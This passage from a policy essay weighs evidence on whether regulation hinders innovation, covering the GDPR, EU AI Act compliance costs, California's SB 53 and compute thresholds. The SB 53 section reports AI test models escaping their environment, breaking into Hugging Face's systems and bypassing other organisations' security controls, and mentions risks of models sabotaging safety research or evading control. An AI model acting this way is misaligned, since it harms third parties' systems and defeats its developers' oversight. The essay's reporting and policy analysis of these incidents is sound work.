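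The weak form is plausible for AI. Developers who must test every model have a reason to invent cheaper and better tests, and what they learn about a model's failures may help them improve it. The strong form would require those improvements, or extra sales to reassured customers, to earn developers more than the testing costs. Lev-Aretz and Strandburg point out that a rule can be worthwhile for its benefits to everyone else even if developers do not profit from it.

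### What carries over to AI

Safety test results reveal much less about how to build a product than a patent does. A patent must explain an invention clearly enough for a skilled reader to make it. A safety report might state that a model gave dangerous medical advice in 3% of trials, which would do little to help a competitor train a similar model. A detailed account of the training data would help more. A law that requires both the account and the test results could have very different effects on innovation from one that requires only the test results.

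Competitors can benefit from information even when it doesn't explain how to make a product, as the European accounts show. If a report reveals that a model has suddenly become good at designing proteins, other developers will know that this is achievable and may move researchers to work on it. But they can also use the report to find and fix the same safety flaws in their own models, and the disclosing company loses few sales when they do.

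AI methods also spread quickly without any legal duty to disclose them, as the short American lead suggests, and anyone can study a product by using it. A report published on the day a model is released may reveal little that competitors would not learn within months. This reduces both the harm from copying and the benefit from shared knowledge. Hegde and colleagues found that early publication had its largest effects in fields where patents took longest and inventors valued secrecy most. The closest match in AI is a model that a company uses only internally, since outsiders cannot examine it. The public would learn the most from disclosure about such models, but disclosure that included technical details would also harm the developer the most.

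It is harder to predict which firms would gain. In Europe, the largest companies always had to publish their accounts, so stricter rules mainly exposed their smaller competitors. Frontier AI laws usually require only the largest developers to disclose, so small AI firms could learn from them without revealing anything themselves. Breuer and colleagues could not tell whether large companies gained because the rules mainly exposed their competitors or because large companies are better at using what they learn. Small AI firms should expect to benefit only if the first explanation is right.

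The implant study may be a closer guide to AI liability. Galasso and Luo name AI and robotics as fields where suppliers might withdraw in the same way, because the harms are hard to predict and many of the firms building products are small enough to go bankrupt. A frontier developer might earn little from a start-up that uses its model to read X-rays. If injured patients could sue the developer for everything the start-up could not pay, the developer might forbid medical uses. Frontier research would continue, as research on plastics did, but fewer medical firms would enter the market and hospitals would have fewer products to adopt.

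But an AI developer has far more control over its product than DuPont had over a jaw implant, because it decides how the model behaves and can test it for medical errors. The 1998 law protected only suppliers that had no part in the design, so a similar law for AI would suit a chip maker or a company that rents out computers better than a model developer. Evidence from device manufacturers suggests that developers might respond to lawsuits by making safer models, unless the expected damages were large enough to drive them out of the market.

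### A study that could settle the matter

Studies of Europe's data-protection law are more relevant to AI than studies of implants, but an experiment would give a clearer answer. A legislature could divide AI products into 40 markets, such as tools for radiology, tutoring and contract review, and randomly assign 20 to each of two groups. In the first group, every developer would publish its safety tests from the first year. In the second, developers would run the same tests but give the results only to the regulator, and would start publishing three years later. Because developers in both groups would pay for testing, any difference between the groups would come from publication.

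Randomly assigning disclosure rules to whole markets is better than assigning them to individual companies, because the total for each market includes both the losses of the companies that disclose and the gains of those that learn from them.

Researchers would measure research spending, the number of new firms, sales to users such as hospitals, and the models' scores on tests that developers had not seen. Suppose research spending grew by 12% in both groups, but in the markets that required publication, 30% fewer firms entered and hospitals bought 20% more. Publication would then have discouraged entry and helped adoption without changing research spending. A legislature could keep the duty to publish and help new firms pay the cost.

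Researchers would learn less from an experiment like this about frontier developers, because there are too few of them to divide into groups. But each developer runs hundreds of tests, so a regulator could publish a random half of the results at once and the rest a year later, withholding any that would help attackers. Researchers could then see whether competitors repaired the published flaws sooner and whether customers changed what they bought. They still could not tell how much a developer would have invested without any disclosure requirement.

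## Whether regulation explains Europe's lag in digital technology

Europe has much more digital law than the United States and far fewer large technology companies. Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, reports that European companies hold less than 4% of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, against 73% for American ones, and that American companies invest six times as much in AI. Critics of regulation conclude that the law caused the gap. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned the EU that it was "late to the race" in AI because of its digital rules, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?*

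In *The Future of European Competitiveness*, a September 2024 report for the European Commission, Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, attributed much of the EU's economic lag behind the United States and China to its weak technology sector. He partly blamed regulation, counting about 100 EU technology laws and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and he thought small companies bore the heaviest burden. He also blamed a divided market and a lack of risk capital. Close to 30% of the "unicorns" (start-ups worth more than $1 billion) founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States.

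Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, agrees with Draghi about how the market and capital contribute to Europe's lag in digital technology, but disagrees with him about how much digital law contributes.

### Bradford's five causes

European start-ups outgrow their home markets early, and to expand within the EU they must deal with 24 official languages and, in many areas of law, 27 sets of national rules. Amazon could start by selling English-language books to the whole United States, but no bookseller could reach all of Europe with books in one language. In 2015, only 4% of the digital services used in the EU came from another member state. In a 2019 survey, more than 60% of European businesses called value-added tax procedures a significant obstacle to trading in other member states. Bradford infers that EU-wide laws often help companies, because without a common data-protection law they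 would face 27 different ones. American opponents of the patchwork of state laws use the same reasoning to argue for federal preemption.

European founders can usually raise their first funds, but they also have a harder time later, when the ratio of European to American venture capital falls by about half. American pension funds have been free to back start-ups since the late 1970s, and by some estimates that change increased the money in venture funds tenfold within a few years. Most European pension funds still face tight limits on such investments. The American government also paid for much of the early research, including the forerunner of the internet, through its defence research agency.

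Bankruptcy law can affect whether people start a company at all. Founders often begin with their own savings and personal credit, so a failed business can leave them in debt for years. The legal scholar John Armour compared the United States with ten European jurisdictions and found that harsher personal bankruptcy laws discourage people from founding risky firms. The OECD found that the consequences of failure for entrepreneurs were mildest in the United States, Canada and Turkey, and that Sweden was among the countries where they were most severe. Sweden fits the theory poorly, because it also produced Spotify, which Bradford names as perhaps the one European technology company that internet users everywhere know.

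The United States also recruits more of the world's talent than Europe does. Immigrants helped found 55% of America's billion-dollar start-ups. About 60% of top AI researchers work at American institutions and 11% at European ones. More than half of those in America came from abroad. Ali Ghodsi left Sweden in 2009 to spend a year at Berkeley, then stayed and co-founded the data company Databricks in San Francisco.

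In a shorter essay on the same theme, Bradford adds rigid labour rules as a fifth cause. A European start-up that cannot easily dismiss people is more cautious about hiring them on generous terms. Several EU countries also enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. California does not, so ideas spread between companies there as staff change jobs.

Most of these obstacles are themselves laws, including the pension limits, bankruptcy codes, visa rules and employment protections. The French firms that stop growing at 49 workers show how labour rules can hold back innovation. Bradford therefore defends only digital regulation, and a reader could accept her whole account and still believe that Europe regulates business too much.

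### What the timing proves

Europe's lag in digital technology began before the rules that critics blame for it. Google was founded in 1998 and Facebook in 2004, when Europe regulated the digital economy lightly. A 2000 directive barred EU countries from making platforms monitor everything their users posted, which was close to the American position. The European Commission did not open its first competition investigation into Google until 2010, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect only in 2018.

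This is good evidence that strict digital law did not create the gap, but such law could still make it harder for Europe to catch up. Europe also regulated the use of personal data before 2010. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky once argued that if the whole world had lived under Europe's 1995 data-protection directive, "we might not have had Facebook, Gmail, or Amazon".

Bradford also argues that EU rules have mainly affected large American companies, which kept innovating, though she concedes that they might have innovated even more without the rules. These companies can afford hundreds of lawyers, so their experience is weak evidence of how the rules affect a European start-up. Zarsky, who reviewed her article for Jotwell in 2025, found her arguments intriguing but thought each could be countered.

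Causes are also hard to rank because their effects can multiply. Suppose that 100 start-ups would succeed in the United States. In Europe, scarce capital halves the number to 50, a divided market halves it again to 25, and digital rules cut it by a fifth, to 20. The rules account for only 5 of the 80 missing successes, so Bradford would be right to call them a minor cause. Yet repealing them would increase successes by a quarter, from 20 to 25. That increase would matter to a government that can change its digital law next year but needs decades to merge 27 capital markets.

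### The GDPR and the missing apps

The GDPR offers the best chance to measure the effect of regulation directly, because it changed the rules across the EU at once, on 25 May 2018. Companies need a legal basis, often the user's consent, to process personal data. They must let people see, correct and erase their data, design systems to protect it, and in many cases appoint a data protection officer. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of annual revenue, whichever is larger. The law covers companies anywhere in the world that handle the data of people in the EU.

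In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect. The store shrank by about a third in a year. The rate at which new apps arrived then fell by 47.2%.

The economists worry more about the apps that never appeared, because nobody can tell in advance which will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as much as the total number of new apps, so the loss wasn't limited to apps that few people would have used. Janßen and colleagues use a model of what users want from apps to estimate that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the benefit they get from the market.

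The link to the GDPR is much less certain than these figures suggest. Janßen and colleagues compared developers by location and found that 42.1% of apps from the EU had disappeared within a year. In six countries outside the EU, including India, Japan and Israel, the share ranged from 37.7% to 50%. A standard difference-in-differences estimate would put the law's effect on exits near zero. The researchers interpret the similar rates as a sign that the law reached developers everywhere, but acknowledge that they have no control group.

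Google itself may have caused many of the exits. It was removing outdated, copied and privacy-violating apps from its store during these years, and Apple's store shrank by only about 3% in the quarter after the GDPR took effect. Janßen and colleagues reject this explanation because the Google purges they identified came well before the law or long after it. They also found that 29.7% of apps that asked for sensitive data left within a quarter, compared with 15.6% of the others, but a purge aimed at privacy violations would have produced the same pattern.

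The fall in new apps is stronger evidence because it also happened in Apple's store. It began before May 2018, which may have been because developers saw the law coming or because the market was running out of easy ideas. The most direct evidence is a survey of 650 German app developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built. Those answers point to a real loss, but the survey missed developers who had given up altogether and cannot confirm a loss as large as a third.

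### Investment, competition and data under the GDPR

In a 2021 article in *Marketing Science*, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture deals in the EU and the United States before and after the law took effect. They found that monthly deals in the EU fell by about a quarter relative to those in the United States. This design is stronger than the app study's because it has a comparison group, but it cannot rule out that American investment boomed for other reasons. The effect may also have faded. According to Bradford, American venture firms tripled their investment in European start-ups between 2020 and 2021, though interest rates were low everywhere at the time.

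The GDPR also helped some of the companies its supporters most wanted to restrain. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 websites' use of outside suppliers for advertising, analytics and similar services. In the week after the law took effect, websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15% for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so market concentration rose by 17%, largely to the advantage of Google and Facebook. Both changes had disappeared overall by the end of 2018, but the law's effect lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

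*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), by Mert Demirer and colleagues, uses records from a large cloud-computing provider. After the GDPR took effect, EU firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing, compared with similar American firms. The paper estimates that the law acted like a 20% rise in the cost of data. That is a serious handicap for AI developers, who need a great deal of data. But the EU passed the law partly to reduce the personal data companies keep, so some of the 26% reduction was intended.

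Studies have found gains as well:

- **Less intrusive apps.** Apps asked for less sensitive information after the law, although Janßen and colleagues note that this partly continued an earlier trend.
- **More valuable customers.** Guy Aridor and colleagues found that an online travel company could observe about 12.5% fewer consumers once people could refuse tracking, but that advertisers valued the remaining ones more, which offset much of the loss.
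- **More incremental innovation.** Knut Blind, Crispin Niebel and Christian Rammer found that firms moved resources from radical innovations to small improvements. Whether that is a gain depends on what Europe lacks, and Draghi thought it lacked radical innovation.

Bradford's favourite example of a gain is Apple, which in 2021 began asking iPhone users whether apps could track them. Apple's advertising revenue rose sharply, while Meta, the owner of Facebook, saw its share price fall 26% after disclosing what the change would cost it. This shows that privacy can sell, but Apple is American and made the change as a business strategy, so the example is little evidence of whether the GDPR helped European companies.

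The studies show that the GDPR imposed costs, especially on small firms and firms that depend on data, but they do not show that it explains Europe's lag. The largest estimate, from the app stores, is the least certain, and the best-designed study of competition found an effect that had mostly disappeared within seven months.

### What the AI Act costs

The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI, sets heavy requirements for "high-risk" systems in areas such as recruitment and education, and requires little more than disclosure for some others. A developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep records, arrange human oversight and test its accuracy. Estimates of the cost of complying depend heavily on which systems they include, and an early mistake about which to include still affects the debate.

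In a 2021 study for the Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that complying with these duties would cost €29,277 a year for a system that cost €170,000 to develop, or about 17% of the development cost. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, then calculated that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. The Center had in effect applied the 17% to all AI spending.

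Renda and colleagues objected that the figure applied only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be 5% to 15% of all AI systems, and only to companies that had none of the required practices in place. If 10% of AI spending went to high-risk systems, even a 17% increase in spending on those systems would add 1.7% to total AI spending.

The lower number still conceals large differences between companies. Recent reports repeat similar costs per system: 송 (2026), in *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담*, gives about €29,300 a year, and Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, gives a Commission range of €23,850 to €40,400. Suppose that a ten-person firm with €1 million in annual revenue and a large company with €1 billion each sell one system that sorts job applications. At €29,300 a year, compliance costs them:

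€29,300 ÷ €1,000,000 = 2.9% of revenue

€29,300 ÷ €1,000,000,000 = 0.003% of revenue

Relative to revenue, compliance costs the small firm a thousand times as much as the large company. If the small firm keeps a tenth of its revenue as profit, compliance takes 29% of that profit. The large company could pay for 100 such systems with 0.3% of its revenue.

A firm may also have to set up a quality management system, the internal procedures that keep a product up to standard. Renda and colleagues estimated that building one from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. Even the lower setup estimate is 19% of the ten-person firm's annual revenue. A medical device maker that already has such a system would pay much less.

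Small firms can also take on these duties without building their own model. Mills (2026) points out in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a company becomes responsible as if it were the provider when it puts its own name on another developer's system or adapts it for a high-risk use. A recruitment start-up that adapts a general chatbot to rank candidates could therefore have all the duties of a provider.

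### Duties on general-purpose models

The Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI systems by their use, which left no obvious place for models with many uses. The Council and the European Parliament added a chapter on these general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, according to European Parliament Research.

Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Developers of those models must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, secure the model and report serious incidents. On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties.

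For a company that spends hundreds of millions of euros on a model, writing these documents costs almost nothing by comparison. Delay and legal risk matter more. The company might postpone a European launch because its lawyers were unsure how much of its training data it had to describe, even if writing the description took only a week.

### The Digital Omnibus

By 2025, the Commission had accepted part of the critics' case and proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The European Parliament adopted the AI part of the package in June 2026. The final law, Regulation 2026/1744, gives developers of standalone high-risk systems 16 more months, until 2 December 2027, and postpones the duties for AI built into regulated products until August 2028. It does not postpone Article 50 of the AI Act, which requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. That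 duty took effect on 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026).

The Omnibus also simplifies the duties of smaller organisations and restricts AI that produces non-consensual intimate deepfakes or child sexual abuse images, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* describes. But it keeps the eight areas of standalone high-risk use, with the same duties on risk management, data and human oversight. Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says Brussels has only bought itself time.

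Delaying the rules also does harm. A company that prepared for August 2026 spent money that its slower rivals did not have to spend, and it now has reason to wait before preparing for the next deadline. An investor considering a high-risk product in 2026 still does not know whether legislators will change the rules again before they take effect. Supporters of open institutions praise European law for its predictability, but in this case it was not very predictable.

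### Whether the Act has changed investment or launches

Economists do not yet seem to have isolated the AI Act's effect on investment. The Act's most expensive duties do not apply yet, and AI investment has been rising everywhere.

Delayed launches are easier to see, but their causes are harder to establish. Meta brought its social network Threads to the EU in December 2023, five months after the American launch, and Apple held its main AI features back from European iPhones until spring 2025. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms, and Meta cited uncertainty about coming EU rules. Neither delay came from the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems. Both companies were also fighting the rules they cited, which gave them a reason to make the drawbacks visible to European customers.

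Defenders of the Act have mostly answered with arguments rather than measurements. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte et al., 2025) points to the Act's regulatory sandboxes for supervised testing, in which companies avoid fines if they follow the agreed plan. It also cites aviation, where the risk of a fatal accident fell from one in 25,000 departures in 1959 to one in 29 million as safety rules tightened. This is a strong argument for safety rules, although engines and training also improved, but it does not show that the rules produced more inventions. The paper also defines innovation as responsible innovation, so a harmful product that the Act prevents does not count as a loss, and good regulation could hardly reduce innovation.

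### When regulation helps industry

In September 2026, the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, tried to draw general lessons in its report *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (Meyers and de Streel, 2026). The report rejects both the idea that deregulation would cure Europe's lag and the idea that regulation drives innovation by itself. The project had support from Amazon, Microsoft and several national regulators, so its backers came from both sides of the debate.

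Meyers and de Streel are sceptical that regulation spurs innovation, because companies usually pursue profitable innovations without it. They think rules can help when there is a specific market failure. A dominant company may be blocking newcomers, as telephone monopolies once did by controlling which devices people could connect. Companies may also be waiting for one another to act. In the early 1990s, the EU required a single mobile phone standard, GSM, which gave Nokia and Ericsson a continent-wide market while American companies competed over several standards. Rules can also make companies pay for the harm they cause, as carbon pricing does, or reward quality and safety, at which European firms already excel.

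Even then, a rule that makes an old technology expensive helps only if companies have a better one within reach. Otherwise it just raises costs. Meyers and de Streel find reasonable evidence that regulation can redirect innovation, the weaker form of the Porter hypothesis, but they think digital rules are less likely than environmental ones to increase innovation. Digital technology changes fast and unpredictably, often through newcomers that lawmakers didn't consult when they wrote the law.

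They also doubt how much Europe gains from the Brussels Effect, the spread of EU rules through global companies. Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, for example, offer GDPR protections to users worldwide. In chemicals, EU safety law helped European producers compete with cheaper Chinese rivals because the Europeans were already good at what the law demanded. In digital markets, Europe has mostly exported its rules without building companies of similar reach. The GDPR did not create the thriving European privacy technology industry that legislators had hoped for.

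Because American companies follow some European law at home, its true cost may also be larger than a comparison between the two continents suggests.

For digital markets, Meyers and de Streel recommend combining broad principles with official guidance, as long as companies that follow the guidance are safe from punishment. They also want regulators to be held accountable for their effect on innovation. Both proposals would add due process and accountability on the government's side, because companies would get clear answers in advance and could hold regulators responsible for late ones.

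### Which rules the evidence condemns

The strongest objections to European digital law concern three of its features. Limits on the use of data make some products less profitable or impossible. In a survey of German developers, 38% of those who relied on advertising said their revenue had fallen under the GDPR. Fixed administrative duties burden small firms, and 85% of the developers named such burdens as a challenge. Uncertainty about the law adds to both problems, as 36% said they did not know in detail what it required.

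None of these is chiefly a transparency rule. Having to obtain consent before using data restricts a company whether or not it publishes anything. The GDPR does contain transparency duties, such as telling users what happens to their data, but economists have measured the effects of the law as a whole, so the European evidence does not show how much of the harm, if any, came from those duties.

Renda and colleagues estimated the cost of each duty in the AI Act, so the cost of documentation and disclosure can be roughly separated from the rest. Of the €29,277 a year, documentation and record-keeping accounted for €4,390 and information for users for €3,627, together about 27%. Human oversight, accuracy and security accounted for 63%, and the quality of training data for the rest. A law that required only the documents and the information would cost the ten-person firm about €8,000 a year,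 or 0.8% of its revenue, if the firm did not also have to run new tests to produce what it reports.

Weak enforcement is a separate failing, one of accountability. Bradford accepts that European privacy regulators brought few cases in the GDPR's early years and often settled for modest fines. Ireland, where many large American technology companies have their European headquarters, drew particular criticism before it fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023. The companies with the most data faced no penalty of that size until five years after the GDPR took effect, although small developers had paid for lawyers and data protection officers from the start.

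## What the first AI transparency laws have done

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, consists mostly of disclosure duties. It therefore provides more direct evidence about transparency than the GDPR or the AI Act, which combine disclosure with many other duties. But the evidence covers less than a year and only a few companies.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Developers with annual revenue of $500 million or more have heavier duties, above all to publish a safety framework. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the framework must cover how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological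 weapon, carrying out a serious cyberattack by itself or evading human control. It must also cover how the company protects its models from theft and tampering.

A company must follow the safety measures it publishes, though it can still change them. It may not make misleading statements about its compliance.

A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. If unauthorised access to a model or loss of control over it causes injury or damage, the developer generally has 15 days to report the incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report safety violations. Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets and national security. The attorney general enforces the law, with fines of up to $1 million.

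Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue promises in its framework to test whether each of its models can help someone make viruses. In April it releases a model with a safety report. In June thieves steal the model and use it to damage a hospital's computers, so the developer has 15 days to tell the state. In August an engineer discovers that her colleagues skipped the virus test in April. If she reports this, the attorney general can seek a fine for the broken promise.

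If an AI company skipped a test and the engineer who knew kept quiet, the state would probably never find out. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the law narrowed which employees are protected, which weakens one of the few checks that don't depend on the company's account.

### The bill California rejected, and the states that followed

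SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have relied less on employees coming forward. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, hire outside auditors every year and keep the ability to shut a model down promptly (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). An auditor might have found the skipped virus test without help from the engineer.

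SB 53 kept the earlier bill's disclosure requirements but dropped most of its other provisions. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the law to lobbying by the technology industry and lists liability provisions among those removed. SB 53 also kept the plan for CalCompute, a public computing platform for researchers, which could help some people who cannot afford to train large models.

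New York and Illinois have since adopted frontier laws that, like SB 53, require transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Ziosi and colleagues credit SB 53 with inspiring both. New York's law, the RAISE Act, covers models deployed in the state, so Perault and Ramaswamy fear it could apply to a developer with no customers there. The similarity of the three laws should limit the cost of complying with all of them. Congress could still replace all three with a federal law.

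### A dispute over one sentence in a framework

In February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the accusation as a possible first test of the law.

OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards on models with a high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model to reach that risk level. The Midas Project said OpenAI released it without the safeguards.

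OpenAI replied that a model needs them only if it also has "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that this one did not. It conceded that its framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes. The Midas Project answered that an older and weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

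The case shows a weakness in a law that holds companies to commitments they write themselves. A regulator can check whether a company has kept a promise to hold back any model scoring above 20% on a named test. A promise of "appropriate safeguards" is much harder to check, so a cautious lawyer will recommend that wording. Unless the state sets a minimum level of detail, SB 53 may reward the vaguest frameworks. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail among the choices California has to make as it implements the law.

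The fine is also small for companies of this size. A developer that only just qualifies for the heavier duties, with $500 million in annual revenue, takes in $125 million a quarter:

$1 million ÷ $125 million = 0.8%

For a developer that takes in $10 billion a quarter, the maximum fine of $1 million equals about 13 minutes of revenue. If breaking its framework let that developer release a model a month early and earn an extra $50 million, it would keep 98% of the gain after the fine. Nolan reports that penalties could run into millions of dollars, depending on how serious a violation is and how long it lasts, but even a $10 million fine would leave the developer with $40 million of the gain.

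An official finding could cost the company more than the fine if it drove away customers, especially cautious ones such as hospitals and banks.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The attack later helped persuade Amodei to call for slower frontier AI development. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that none of these events triggered SB 53. State officials said the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

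Under SB 53, companies mostly have to report an incident only if it causes injury or damage. That excludes many of what aviation would call near misses, which Nguyen wants companies to report. Legislators had a practical reason to set a high threshold, since a developer that runs millions of tests could send a small state office more reports of minor misbehaviour than it could handle. But a model breaking out of its test environment and into another company's computers is not minor misbehaviour.

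In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) concludes that the AI Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, but warns that future incidents may not be covered by this requirement.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation, for which he did not need an incident report, and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The next day OpenAI said it had notified 100 outside organisations about misbehaviour by its models, Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Some of the models had bypassed an organisation's security controls, and others may have disrupted an online service. A coalition of state attorneys general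 also demanded transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. So far officials have put more visible pressure on OpenAI through investigations than through the reporting system set up for that purpose.

OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, asked California in August to strengthen it. Its proposal would require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen their cybersecurity throughout development. It would define a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise confidential information, but this definition would have covered the July attack. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites an expert who thinks the change could also protect OpenAI's head start, since smaller rivals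 would struggle to pay for the required controls.

On 18 September, Governor Newsom issued an order reviving parts of SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Moses reports that he asked state agencies to recommend by 16 November how to approach compulsory independent checks, auditors inside AI companies, "kill switches" and wider incident reporting. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Pho that the veto had been a mistake.

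### Compliance costs and the pace of releases

Nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of what SB 53 costs developers, but a rough calculation suggests that the paperwork is cheap for the companies with the heaviest duties. If a developer with $500 million in revenue employed ten people at $400,000 each to write its framework and reports, it would spend $4 million a year, or 0.8% of revenue. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% on the same team.

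Security was the larger expense in 2026. OpenAI said that stricter controls on training and evaluation had required "substantial engineering work" and brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also paused some internal work on a model called Astra after finding that the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. SB 53 did not order those controls, and OpenAI had just suffered a very public failure, so the law does not explain the whole delay. But SB 53 does require OpenAI to follow its published framework, which may have made the pause harder to avoid. If California adopts OpenAI's amendments, the law will require more of this spending.

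Frontier developers kept releasing models rapidly all year, which is good evidence against the prediction that a state disclosure law would halt frontier AI. The law may still have slowed them, because AI is also speeding up their research and could hide the delay. Suppose a company released six models in 2025 and, with better AI tools, would have released twelve in 2026 without the law. If complying with the law prevented one release, the public would see eleven models, almost twice as many as the year before, and might conclude that the law had no effect.

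Researchers would need a similar group of developers not covered by the law to estimate what would have been released without it. Smaller AI companies are a poor comparison because they do different work, and there are too few frontier developers for reliable statistics. SB 53 also resembles what leading companies already did voluntarily. Even if researchers firmly established that it placed little burden on those companies, they would learn little about the burden of compulsory audits or official approval, which would require the companies to do something new.

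### Frontier models below the threshold

On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer published figures on the company's training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and many used considerably less. According to the post, the count already includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code, so that stage does not put those models over California's line.

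SB 53 still applies to Anthropic. The law covers any developer that has trained at least one model above the threshold, and "most" suggests that Anthropic has trained some. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the LessWrong post, guesses that these include Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5. If so, Anthropic still needs a safety framework. But the report due at release is required for each frontier model, so Anthropic could release a model below the threshold without that report, even if the model was among the most capable in the world.

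Nesov also guesses that Opus 4.6 was below the line. Anthropic still published a system card, which describes a model's abilities and risks, and a separate report on the risk of Opus 4.6 sabotaging its developers' work. METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, reviewed the second report. If Nesov is right, Anthropic disclosed more about Opus 4.6 than SB 53 required, which is encouraging about Anthropic but means the law deserves little of the credit. Published documents also cannot prove that a company met every duty, because the public cannot tell whether it reported every incident.

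The gap is wider for a developer that never crosses the threshold. A company with $2 billion in revenue could train each of its models with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and match the abilities of its larger rivals' models, and California would not require a framework or incident reports from it.

More companies will be able to do this as training becomes more efficient. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a sixth each year. A model that needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations at the start would need:

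10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> after one year

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 36 ≈ 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> after two years

By then the same abilities would fall below the EU's lower threshold too.

Forecasters used to worry about the opposite problem, that too many models would exceed the thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) predicted that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. The research group Epoch AI warned that regulators would have to handle many models or raise their thresholds over time. Both forecasts could still prove right about the number of models. But a legislature that raised its threshold to keep that number manageable would miss more models like Anthropic's, so the number of operations alone cannot identify the models that matter.

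*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) had recommended that regulators use computation more modestly, as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look. They would update the threshold and combine it with other measures. Computation is useful as a first filter because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

Two other measures could be added:

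- **Pretraining loss.** This shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan values loss as a research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in their ability to hack a computer.
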